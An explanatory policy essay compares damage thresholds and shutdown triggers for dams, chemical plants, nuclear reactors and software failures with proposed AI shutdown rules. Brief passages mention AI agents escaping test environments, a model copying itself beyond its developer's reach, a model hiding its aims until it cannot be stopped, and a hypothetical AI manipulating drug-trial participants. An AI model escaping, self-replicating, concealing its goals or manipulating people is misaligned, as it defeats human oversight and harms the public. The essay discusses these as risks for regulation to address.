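FEMA leaves the threshold rates, widths and distances blank, because a safe amount of seepage at one dam could be alarming at another. The dam owner's staff fill them in beforehand and choose the emergency level when something happens. Local officials then decide whether to evacuate, and once the level is "imminent failure" they may assume the dam has already failed. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns many western dams, instead numbers its levels from 1 to 4 according to the threat of flooding to people downstream.

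A dam owner who sees cloudy water can raise the alarm without first predicting how many people would die. Cloudy water usually means that the flow is carrying soil out of the dam. AI companies have a few similar warning signs, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, but they have far less experience of which signs come before a disaster.

### Oroville, 2017

Oroville Dam in California is the tallest in the United States. On 7 February 2017, part of its main spillway's concrete chute broke up while carrying about 52,500 cubic feet of water a second, a third of what the spillway had carried in 1997. According to the Independent Forensic Team's *Oroville Dam Spillway Incident* (2018), water had entered through cracks and joints and lifted the slab. The flow then tore away the weak rock underneath.

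Operators closed the gates to examine the damage, then had to choose between sending more water down the broken chute and letting the lake rise over an emergency spillway that had never carried water. Dam engineers and geologists preferred to use the chute. Managers feared that debris and high water in the river would flood the power station, so on the evening of 10 February they cut the flow down the chute from 65,000 to 55,000 cubic feet a second. The water threatening the power station was already falling, but several of the people involved later told investigators they hadn't known.

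The lake rose over the emergency spillway the next morning. By the afternoon of 12 February, the water was eroding the hillside back towards the spillway's crest, which is one of FEMA's sample signs of imminent failure. Officials ordered about 188,000 people to leave. Operators opened the main gates further, the overflow stopped that evening, and the crest held.

Officials acted on the visible emergency sign without waiting for deaths, but routine inspections had failed for decades before that. The chute cracked above its drains within a month of construction, and a 1969 report described the heavy flow from the drains as "mystifying but probably not dangerous". Inspectors came to regard both as normal. Crews repaired the chute at least five times between 1977 and 2013, and many inspectors viewed it only from the top, where they couldn't see the steep section.

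A safety review in 2014 identified essentially the failure that happened three years later. The reviewers ruled it out because they judged that it wouldn't release the whole reservoir. They may have been right about that, but the failure still forced a large population from their homes. AI laws that require developers to assess only catastrophic risk could lead to the same mistake, because a developer could set aside a fault after deciding it wouldn't kill more than 50 people.

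The reviewers also wrongly assumed that the hillside would not erode. Outside groups had questioned whether the emergency spillway was safe, and in 2005 the California Department of Water Resources, which owns the dam, replied in a memorandum that the spillway stood on bedrock "that will not erode". Drilling records attached to the memorandum showed deeply weathered rock. The federal regulator received both, and the Independent Forensic Team found no sign that the regulator had noticed the contradiction. The team thought it likely that no real spillway expert had ever played a significant part in designing, inspecting or repairing the spillways. Requiring owners to submit evidence is of limited use unless the regulator has staff who can interpret it.

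### Edenville, 2018 to 2020

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses private hydroelectric dams, revoked the licence of the owner of Edenville Dam in Michigan because the dam's spillways were too small. The dam collapsed 20 months later. FERC requires a dam like Edenville to withstand the "probable maximum flood", the largest flood that the worst reasonable combination of weather and ground conditions could produce. Edenville's spillways could pass about half of that flood.

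FERC's *Order Revoking License* (2018) recounts how long the commission had waited:

- January 1999. FERC staff told the previous owner that spillway capacity was their main concern.
- June 2004. Boyce Hydro took over the licence. Over the next decade it missed one deadline after another, and staff granted many extensions.
- June 2017. Staff issued a formal compliance order.
- November 2017. They ordered the company to stop generating electricity. A court partly suspended that order in February 2018.
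- September 2018. The commission revoked the licence.

Boyce Hydro argued that revocation would not improve the spillways, because it would end the income meant to pay for the work and leave the problem to the state. FERC replied that a company can't keep the benefits of a licence while breaking its terms, and that Boyce Hydro hadn't asked any bank for a loan. It concluded that revocation could not harm public safety, since Michigan already regulated more than 1,000 dams. But Michigan required tall, high-hazard dams to pass only half of the probable maximum flood, so a dam with about half the capacity it needed under federal rules could come close to meeting the state's standard.

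The revocation order required the company to disable its generators within 15 days, but it didn't require anyone to lower the lake or change the dam. On 19 May 2020, after heavy rain, the lake stood about 5.5 feet above its normal level, and a section of the embankment gave way in less than ten seconds. The flood then destroyed Sanford Dam downstream. About 10,000 people had to leave, and the water destroyed 150 homes and did more than $200 million of damage, as Flesher (2022) reported for the Associated Press.

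*Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) concluded that Edenville Dam collapsed because loose, wet sand in the embankment suddenly lost its strength. Water never flowed over the top. The builders had left the sand loose in the 1920s, and later engineers had checked the stability of only two places along some 6,000 feet of embankment. FERC's trigger was based on the size of the spillways and did not cover the weak sand. It was still useful, because spillways of the required size would have kept the lake lower and almost certainly prevented the collapse that day, although the weak section would have remained.

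France and colleagues found that revoking the licence "did not reduce the risks". Every penalty available to FERC would have cut the owner's income, and the dams didn't earn the $5 million to $10 million needed for the repair. FERC could order an owner to breach a dam (cut it open to drain the lake) only in an emergency. Michigan could order a breach without an emergency, but its officials were still evaluating the dam when it failed. The investigators recommended that every dam regulator be able to order a breach and carry it out if the owner refuses. Residents who enjoyed the lake would probably have fought such an order, but the threat of losing the lake might also have persuaded them to help pay for the spillways sooner.

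Nobody died, largely because the emergency manager of Midland County began evacuations during the night, more than 12 hours before the collapse. She didn't like the reports she was getting from the dam's operator, and she knew that many of her volunteer firefighters would be at their day jobs by morning. On one reading of the dam's emergency plan, she should have waited until the dam failed. Fixed rules can stop officials from hesitating, as Congress wanted for banks, but a badly written rule could have led to deaths here.

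An AI order could repeat FERC's mistake. If a government barred a company from selling a dangerous model but left the weights on the company's servers, the company would lose the revenue that paid for guarding them, and the weights would still be just as useful to a thief. An order has to deal with the weights as well as the sales.

### European chemical plants

The European Union's main law on chemical accidents is the Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town where a plant released dioxin in 1976. The directive uses separate triggers for coverage, reporting and closure.

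Coverage depends on the quantity of each dangerous substance on the site. A site that can hold 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, and its operator must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it enters the upper tier, and the operator must also produce a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan. Like training compute, the quantity is easy to check but doesn't show whether the operator is careful.

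Annex VI of the directive lists the accidents that a member state must report to the European Commission. Any one of these consequences is enough:

- one death
- six people on the site, or one person outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours
- damage that makes a home outside the site unusable
- at least €2 million of property damage on the site, or €500,000 outside it
- an evacuation or confinement of more than two hours that adds up to 500 person-hours.

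The last test multiplies the number of people by the number of hours. Keeping 200 people indoors for three hours comes to 600 person-hours, which counts, but keeping 100 people indoors for the same time comes to 300, which doesn't. The annex has similar tests for cuts to water, power, gas and telephone services, for damage to land and water, and for effects that cross a border.

States must also report some accidents that hurt nobody. A fire, explosion or leak counts if it involves at least 5 per cent of the substance's upper-tier quantity. For chlorine, that 5 per cent is 1.25 tonnes. The annex also asks states to report near misses of particular technical interest. An AI law could similarly base its threshold on the number of outside machines that an agent entered without permission, whatever it did there.

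Under Article 19, a member state must prohibit the use of a plant, or part of one, when the operator's measures for preventing and limiting major accidents are "seriously deficient", not when one of these figures is reached. In judging the measures, officials must consider any serious failure to carry out the actions required in an inspection report. If the operator has only failed to submit a required document on time, the state may prohibit use but doesn't have to. The operator can appeal in either case.

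Under Article 19, the authority must close a plant once inspectors judge its deficiencies to be serious. But a reluctant inspector can avoid a closure by calling them moderate. The directive limits this discretion somewhat by requiring another inspection within six months of any important breach.

### The US reporting rule and Texas City

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents but can't fine companies or close plants. Under a rule it adopted in 2020, a company has eight hours to report an accidental release that causes a death, an injury or illness requiring admission to hospital, or at least $1 million of property damage. In the EU, a plant's operator must inform national officials as soon as practicable, and the member state has up to a year to send its report to the Commission. Congress told the US board in 1990 to write reporting requirements, but the board did so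 only after a court ordered it to in 2019.

Even the lowest damage threshold is met only after someone is hurt, and a company can have few injuries while the risk of a disaster grows. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded near temporary offices. Fifteen people died and about 180 were injured.

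At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In January 2007, the panel reported weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's US refineries. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment, rather than preventing falls, cuts and other everyday injuries. The panel concluded that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as evidence that its processes were safe.

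It is easy to mistake a falling injury rate for a falling risk of explosion. US companies calculate injuries per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers and 20 injuries a year, mostly sprains and cuts, has a rate of 1.0. Better boots and handrails cut the injuries to 15 and the rate to 0.75. If the refinery also has a fault that will cause an explosion once in 30 years, the rate probably won't reflect it in the other 29.

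There was better evidence at Texas City, where the Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious earlier incidents and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. Managers who had been counting these near misses would have had reason to stop.

AI developers could make BP's mistake with the numbers they publish. A falling rate of rude or mistaken answers is good for customers, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent will break out of a test environment, because the two problems can have different causes, as a slippery floor and an overfilled tower do.

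### Four tiers of warning

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the industry for a common set of process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754, usually called API 754. It ranks events and measurements in four tiers:

1. Serious releases. Under the 2016 edition, a release of material belongs here if it kills someone, injures a worker badly enough to miss a day's work, or leads to a fire or explosion that does at least $100,000 of damage. A large enough release counts even if it harms nobody.
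2. Smaller releases, with lower thresholds such as $2,500 of fire damage.
3. Challenges to safety systems, for example when pressure passes a safe limit and a relief valve has to open.
4. Weaknesses in how the company runs the plant, such as overdue inspections or untrained staff.

Tier 1 mostly covers harm and lost containment, while Tier 4 covers conditions that could lead to them. The theory is that a plant has many lapses for every serious release, so managers who reduce lapses will eventually prevent some releases. High levels in the Texas City tower would have belonged in Tier 3.

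The thresholds are very low so that there are enough events to learn from. A chlorine leak reaches Tier 1 if it releases 25 kilograms within an hour, which is a fiftieth of the quantity that a European government has to report. Even so, a single well-run plant may go years without a Tier 1 event, so its own count is a poor measure of whether it is getting safer.

API 754 recommends that companies publish their Tier 1 and Tier 2 events but keep Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use. Definitions of Tiers 3 and 4 vary between plants, so a public ranking would reward the plants that recorded the least. But this means the public sees only the late indicators. AI reporting laws that apply only after an injury, such as California's rule on stolen weights, similarly limit the state to late indicators.

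### The nuclear action matrix

In April 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced a system that ties its responses to measurements more directly than the chemical rules do. The NRC rates each result green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. Some results are statistics that operators submit every quarter. For example, up to three unplanned emergency shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red.

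The NRC also colour-codes inspectors' findings. For a fault in safety equipment, it estimates how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. These levels set numerical thresholds for the likelihood of an accident, whereas the AI definitions of catastrophic risk require only a "material" risk.

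An action matrix then combines the colours:

| Plant's position | Typical reason | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee response | All results are green | Ordinary inspections |
| Regulatory response | One or two white results | An extra inspection of the cause |
| Degraded performance | One yellow result, or several white ones in the same area of safety | A broader inspection |
| Multiple or repeated degradation | One red result, several yellow ones, or a problem that persists | A review of the whole plant, and possibly a formal order |
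| Unacceptable performance | The NRC loses confidence in the plant's margin of safety | The plant may not operate |

The first four rows work much like the capital levels for banks, with a stronger response at each step. The last step differs because no number of red results automatically closes a reactor. NRC officials use the matrix to decide when to inspect a reactor more closely. To close it, they have to judge after inspecting it that the margin of safety has become unacceptable, on grounds such as repeated serious violations or a loss of confidence in the operator.

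### Davis-Besse, 2002

The system's first big failure came within two years. Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, had green indicators, and the NRC was giving it only ordinary inspections. In March 2002, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which wasn't designed to carry that load, held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

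Nobody was hurt, and no radiation escaped. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly, and its emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

The indicators did not reveal the hole because none of them measured the condition of the lid. One tracked leaks of cooling water, but the operator, FirstEnergy, was losing only a fraction of a gallon a minute to unexplained leaks, and its licence allowed one gallon a minute. That limit could help detect a sudden break, but not a slow leak that dissolved steel over several years. Rust also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors so often that staff had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month, and a photograph from April 2000 shows rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. As at Oroville, people who saw such signs repeatedly had stopped treating them as warnings.

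The NRC also had a chance to act on suspicion. In August 2001, after inspectors found dangerous nozzle cracks at another plant, it asked operators of vulnerable reactors to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor by 31 December, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

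The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency appeared to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a reactor, and that the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC's chairman disputed this, but the physical facts were clear by then and the disagreement was about the right standard of proof. The staff had been entitled to act without knowing about the hole, because a licence holder must provide reasonable assurance that its plant is safe. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors made a similar mistake when they kept gathering evidence instead of acting on what they had.

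In February 2003, the NRC ordered operators of similar reactors to inspect their vessel lids regularly, and more often if the lids were more likely to crack. The order required direct inspection of the steel instead of inferring its condition from other measurements. Davis-Besse did not restart until March 2004.

An AI regulator that relied on a dashboard of test scores could face the same problem. The scores could all be good while a fault developed in something the tests didn't cover, such as the security of the model weights. Someone would still have to inspect the servers in person, and the regulator would need the power to act if a company kept postponing the inspection.

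### How the damage thresholds compare with those for AI

The figures that regulators use for dams and chemicals are tiny next to most of those in the AI proposals:

| Rule | Harm to people | Harm to property | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dam classes, high hazard | One probable death | None needed | Stricter design and inspection |
| Seveso III, Annex VI | One death, or hospital stays for six people on site or one outside | €2 million on site or €500,000 outside | The government reports to the European Commission |
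| Chemical Safety Board rule | One death or hospital admission | $1 million | The company reports within eight hours |
| API 754, Tier 1 (2016 edition) | One death or lost-time injury | $100,000 from a fire or explosion | The company counts and publishes the event |

The Chemical Safety Board's threshold is $1 million, compared with $100 million in the AI Kill Switch Act and $1 billion in Anthropic's draft. But the Board's threshold only triggers a report, which takes a company a few hours, while closing a plant can leave thousands of people without work or electricity.

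BP's other refineries kept running after Texas City, and most chemical plants reopen after a fatal accident, so critics of the draft can't fairly claim that other dangerous industries shut down after one death. Defenders of a high threshold have a harder problem, because regulators in these industries don't wait for 50 deaths either. They mostly don't use a damage figure to decide on closure. FERC revoked Edenville's licence although the dam had killed nobody. Article 19 applies to a plant with a perfect accident record if its safety measures are bad enough, and the NRC can close a reactor that has never hurt anyone.

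The AI thresholds give odd results when applied to the same accidents. Edenville's $200 million of damage would meet the monetary threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act but not the one in Anthropic's draft. Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180, so whether it met a threshold of more than 50 casualties would depend on how many of the injuries were serious. The hole at Davis-Besse was arguably the most dangerous of the three, but it hurt nobody, so it would meet neither casualty threshold on the basis of harm already done.

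Triggers based on a facility's condition, like those based on bank ratios, are hard to copy for AI because there is no agreed measure of danger. Engineers can calculate the maximum flood a dam might face and compare it with the spillway's capacity, and they know how thick a reactor lid should be. An official who called an AI developer's precautions "seriously deficient" would have to defend a judgement that other experts might reject. The older industries also took decades to write their standards, often after accidents.

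Triggers based on conduct are easier to adapt to AI. An AI version of Article 19 could apply when a developer ignored an assessor's findings. Edenville's owner would have met this condition many years before the dam failed, but FERC's remedy would still have needed to include lowering the lake.

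## Whether damage thresholds can stop fast or irreversible failures

A damage threshold could work for AI if the harm grew slowly enough for officials to stop it in time, although regulators in older industries seldom close a site because damage has reached a set amount.

### How much time a damage trigger leaves

Suppose a model's harm doubles at regular intervals, as it might if malicious software were spreading from computer to computer. By the time officials stop it, the harm will be:

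harm = threshold × 2^(intervention lag ÷ doubling time)

If the threshold is $100 million, the harm doubles every day and the lag is five days, the harm grows to $3.2 billion, or 32 times the threshold.

A legislature could also start from the most harm it is willing to tolerate and work out how long officials can take:

longest tolerable lag = doubling time × log2(maximum tolerable harm ÷ threshold)

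The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the threshold and the limit. Going from $100 million to $1 billion takes 3.3 doublings. If the limit is the same as the threshold, officials have no time to act.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets a damage threshold of $100 million and gives developers 15 days to report. If officials first heard of the damage on the last day and stopped the model at once, the damage would have had about 15 days to grow. Starting from $100 million, it would reach about $1 billion in that time if it doubled every 4.5 days, and $3.3 trillion if it doubled daily. Officials might well hear sooner, but they would also need time to decide, and the developer would need time to comply.

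| Harm doubles every | Tolerable lag with a $100 million threshold and a $1 billion limit | Tolerable lag with a $10 million threshold and the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 28 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 1 day | 3.3 days | 6.6 days |
| 4.5 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 100 days | 199 days |

The size of the threshold hardly matters for the fastest failures. If the harm doubles every 8.5 seconds, cutting the threshold to a tenth gives officials only another 28 seconds, compared with another 100 days if the harm doubles monthly.

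*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that in January 2003 the number of computers infected by Slammer, or Sapphire, a self-spreading program, doubled every 8.5 seconds. It reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm* concluded that only a widely installed automatic shutdown could have stopped it.

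### Where the model breaks

Slammer also shows that doubling doesn't last. Starting from one machine, it would have infected 75,000 servers in a little over two minutes at its initial pace. It took up to ten minutes because it "choked on its own traffic", as Route Fifty's *Sapphire signals a new type of threat, experts say* (2003) puts it. The formula overstates the harm once a failure starts to run out of targets, so the $3.3 trillion figure illustrates the danger of lag but isn't a forecast.

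The formula can also understate the harm. If a failure hits everyone at once, the harm can pass both the threshold and the limit before anyone has measured it. The harm may also continue after the activity stops. Officials may take months to learn that the harm has passed the threshold, as in the earlier example of the attack on hospital records.

When harm grows by a steady amount instead of doubling, the tolerable lag is the gap between the threshold and the limit, divided by the loss per minute or per day.

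### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Two well-documented software failures show how these patterns work in practice. Neither was an AI failure.

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital ran faulty software for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but not the eighth, where incoming orders set off a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The software did not register that it had already filled the customers' orders, so it kept trading and turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

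The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, it would have passed $100 million in the tenth minute and taken almost another hour and a half to reach $1 billion. Knight's staff spent the time looking for the cause while the system kept trading. One attempted repair made things worse, because they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function running there too.

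Knight could measure how many shares it held that morning, although nobody could yet measure the loss, which depended on the prices at which the firm later got rid of them. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, and it was taking on an average of about $2.5 million of shares a second. If Knight had linked that limit to an automatic stop, trading could have ended within seconds. A numerical threshold can therefore work against a very fast failure if it is low, automatic and based on exposure rather than the final loss.

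The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 caused harm suddenly. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The company traced the mistake to a bug in the program that checks updates before release. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of its customers' Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal.

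The CrowdStrike outage caused an estimated $5.4 billion in losses, 54 times the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold, but a shutdown order would have achieved nothing because CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update before anyone could have added up the losses. A trigger based on the share of computers affected would have understated the harm. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put that share at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of those machines ran critical services. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* attributes $1.94 billion of the estimated losses to healthcare alone.

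After its faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages. If a first stage had reached only 1 per cent of those computers, and the losses had fallen in proportion, the losses would have been about $54 million. AI developers can release models in stages too, which gives people more time to notice a fault before it reaches most users.

### Four kinds of failure

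A failure is fast here if its damage passes the tolerable limit before officials can stop it, so whether it counts as fast depends partly on how quickly the government can act. A failure is reversible if people can restore or repay most of what was lost.

| Kind of failure | Example | What an order can do once damage reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and reversible | A billing model overcharges millions of customers by a few dollars a month | Stop the overcharging while refunds are still possible |
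| Slow and irreversible | A model that advises on drug doses makes a rare error, and two patients die each month | Prevent later deaths, but not the ones that count towards the threshold |
| Fast and reversible | The Knight and CrowdStrike failures | Little, although money can repair most of the harm |
| Fast and irreversible | Someone uses a model to make a contagious pathogen, and releases it | Almost nothing for the people already at risk |

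The drug-dose model would reach a threshold of ten deaths after five months. It would take more than two years to reach a threshold of more than 50, and would reach it only if someone connected the deaths.

A fast failure can also be irreversible for some of the people it harms. An airline that lost a day's revenue in CrowdStrike's outage could recover, but the harm would have been permanent for a patient who died because a hospital's computers were down.

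### Three failures that nobody can undo

Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the irreversible step comes before any damage. The delay before government intervention should therefore be measured from the release, but a damage threshold starts counting only when someone gets hurt.

Releases of model weights are certain to happen, because many developers publish them deliberately. Weights also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. People disagree about how much harm follows. In July 2024, the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks. Models have become much more capable since then. Monitoring can inform decisions about future releases, but it can't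 undo a release that has already happened.

A contagious pathogen would spread faster than a count of deaths could show. Suppose one infected person in 100 dies, about three weeks after infection, and infections double every three days. By the time the tenth person dies, about 128,000 people have been infected, because about 1,000 had been infected three weeks earlier and that total has since doubled seven times. Switching off the AI model that had helped the attacker would not stop the disease from spreading.

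Estimates of the likelihood come mostly from expert judgement. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If these annual chances stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 3 per cent without such AI and 14 per cent with it. Sceptics reply that the main obstacle is laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't easily supply. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its 1993 anthrax attack killed nobody. That is good evidence that such attacks are hard without AI, but weaker evidence that they would be hard for attackers with expert help at every step.

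A lasting loss of control hasn't happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could still stop the runs its agents depended on. A model that had copied itself to computers its developer couldn't reach might keep running and copy itself again whenever someone found it.

Opinions differ most on this case. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records. The questions weren't identical, and both exercises predate the escapes of 2026. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate a better figure.

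*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and recommends using models, simulations and historical cases as well as observed harm. That likelihood affects how much a society should spend on prevention, but a trigger that waits for damage would come too late to stop fast or irreversible failures, however rare they are.

### The value of waiting

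Supporters of damage triggers would wait for harm before restricting a model, while many safety advocates want developers to wait for better evidence before releasing one. Economists have a way to compare these two kinds of waiting.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) argues that uncertainty about environmental costs will often justify some restriction on an activity. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic model with a piece of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, but an owner who waits can still develop the land later, when they will know more about its worth.

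The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose publishing them brings $2 billion in benefits a year for two years. There is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing in either year leads to $25 billion of harm in the second year. Testers will know whether it is dangerous by the end of the first year.

- Publish now. The benefits are $4 billion and the expected harm is $2.5 billion, which leaves $1.5 billion.
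- Never publish. The result is zero.
- Wait a year, then publish only if the model is safe. There is a 90 per cent chance of gaining $2 billion, worth $1.8 billion on average.

Waiting is worth $300 million more than publishing now, even though it gives up a year of benefits. An analyst who considered only the first two choices would publish now.

Fisher's general result is that choosing after learning the facts is worth at least as much, on average, as fixing the second-period choice in advance. Formally, E[max(A, B)] is never less than max(E[A], E[B]), where E is the expected value and A and B are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing. But the first-year benefits lost by waiting can outweigh this gain. In the example, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above about 9 per cent.

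The argument also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Much of what people know about AI models comes from using them, so a developer might learn fairly little by keeping a model in a laboratory for a year. A developer can often solve this by running the model on its own servers, where the public can use it and the developer can still withdraw it.

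Restrictions can also have irreversible effects. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes this point about global warming, where delaying action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Wrongly shutting down an AI model is usually easier to correct than wrongly failing to act, because the company keeps the weights and can switch the model back on. But a small company might go bankrupt in the meantime, and patients might die waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to find.

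### What waiting for damage gets right

A trigger based on damage relies on better evidence than one based on forecasts. Investigators can examine what failed and who was hurt, and a company will find it harder to dismiss a hundred wrecked computer systems than a worrying test score.

A damage trigger also causes fewer false alarms than a test does, which matters most when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test catches nine of them but also flags a tenth of the 990 harmless ones. Of the 108 flagged models, 99 would be harmless. If officials blocked all 108, they would block 11 safe models for every dangerous one. Under a damage trigger, nearly all of the safe models would stay available.

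These are good reasons to wait when a failure is slow and reversible. Officials could let the billing model run until they had proof and then order refunds. With the drug-dose model, waiting for better evidence would mean more deaths, so the threshold would have to be very low. In a fast failure, officials get the evidence only after the harm is done. They can still use it to make a better decision about the next model, which helps a lot after an outage but very little after a pandemic.

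Small accidents may warn of a larger one. Knight had such a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. Ten months later it lost about 60 times as much. A government with a $100 million trigger would also have missed the warning, because the first loss was far below the threshold.

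Warnings are also less likely for some irreversible failures. A novice who tries and fails to make a pathogen may cause no measurable damage. A model that was hiding its aims might behave well until it could no longer be stopped, so its first serious incident could come too late for people to intervene.

### Making developers pay

The prospect of paying for damage can change a company's behaviour before anything goes wrong. A developer that fears a lawsuit can fix a fault in advance, even one that would have caused harm within seconds. This deterrence is the only benefit of acting after the fact that could prevent a fast failure.

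Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three into a model. Society wants each company to choose the amount of care, x, that minimises

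x + p(x) × h

where x is also the cost of that care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm it would do. A company that faces only liability minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that someone sues and y is the company's assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two expressions are the same and liability works perfectly. If a lawsuit is unlikely or the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company takes too little care.

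An AI disaster could do far more harm than the developer could pay for. Weil, whose proposal is discussed below, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, a loss of $13.7 trillion at the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per life. Suppose a developer with $500 billion in assets could spend $1 billion on a safeguard that cut the chance of this disaster from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The safeguard would save society $1.37 billion on average, so it is worth buying. But it would save the developer only $50 million, because the developer can't lose more than it has. A shutdown order has the same weakness as a penalty, since it can't cost a company more than the company is worth.

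In Shavell's model, regulation falls short because the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is. It sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. If liability still gives companies a useful, though weakened, incentive to reduce risk, the best policy is to combine it with regulation. The regulator can then set a somewhat lower standard, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to do more than it requires. If companies could pay for only a tiny part of the harm, regulation alone works as well as the combination.

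Liability can't make a company guard against a danger it doesn't see, even if the company can pay for the damage. Knight bore a loss 38 times the $12 million penalty that the SEC (2013) later announced, so it already had a strong financial reason to be careful, but its managers had not considered that this system could fail. Shavell's extended model allows for such mistakes. If companies underestimate a risk that the regulator understands, a safety standard can correct the mistake where liability can't.

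### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from advanced AI, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. If an accident showed that something far worse could easily have happened, a court could add punitive damages for that larger risk.

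In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate the victims. Punitive damages would reflect the possibility that a more capable system with the same fault would have hidden it until it could escape human control.

The proposal works only if near misses like this are much more common than catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) estimates that insurers could mostly or fully cover about $20 billion. If 1,000 near misses occur for every $13.7 trillion disaster, the damages for each must be $13.7 billion, which is below that figure. If only ten occur, the damages for each must be $1.37 trillion, which no developer or insurer could pay. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that governments might need to approve models in advance if near misses are rare.

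*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also objects that such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. It adds that courts might struggle to identify accidents that indicate a larger risk, and that developers might not know how to respond to such a noisy signal. The paper proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. Developers would then have a reason to reduce the risk before any accident, although somebody would still have to estimate it.

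Developers could also respond by preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and leaving the larger danger in place. In the online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this was a problem and said that damages should be highest for accidents closely tied to the catastrophic risk. A developer would also have less reason to disclose a near miss if it might have to pay for a disaster that never happened. This would be a loss. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US experts in early 2025 and found that incentives to find and disclose risks were among the two most promising of 11 kinds of measure, though the experts weren't very optimistic about any of them.

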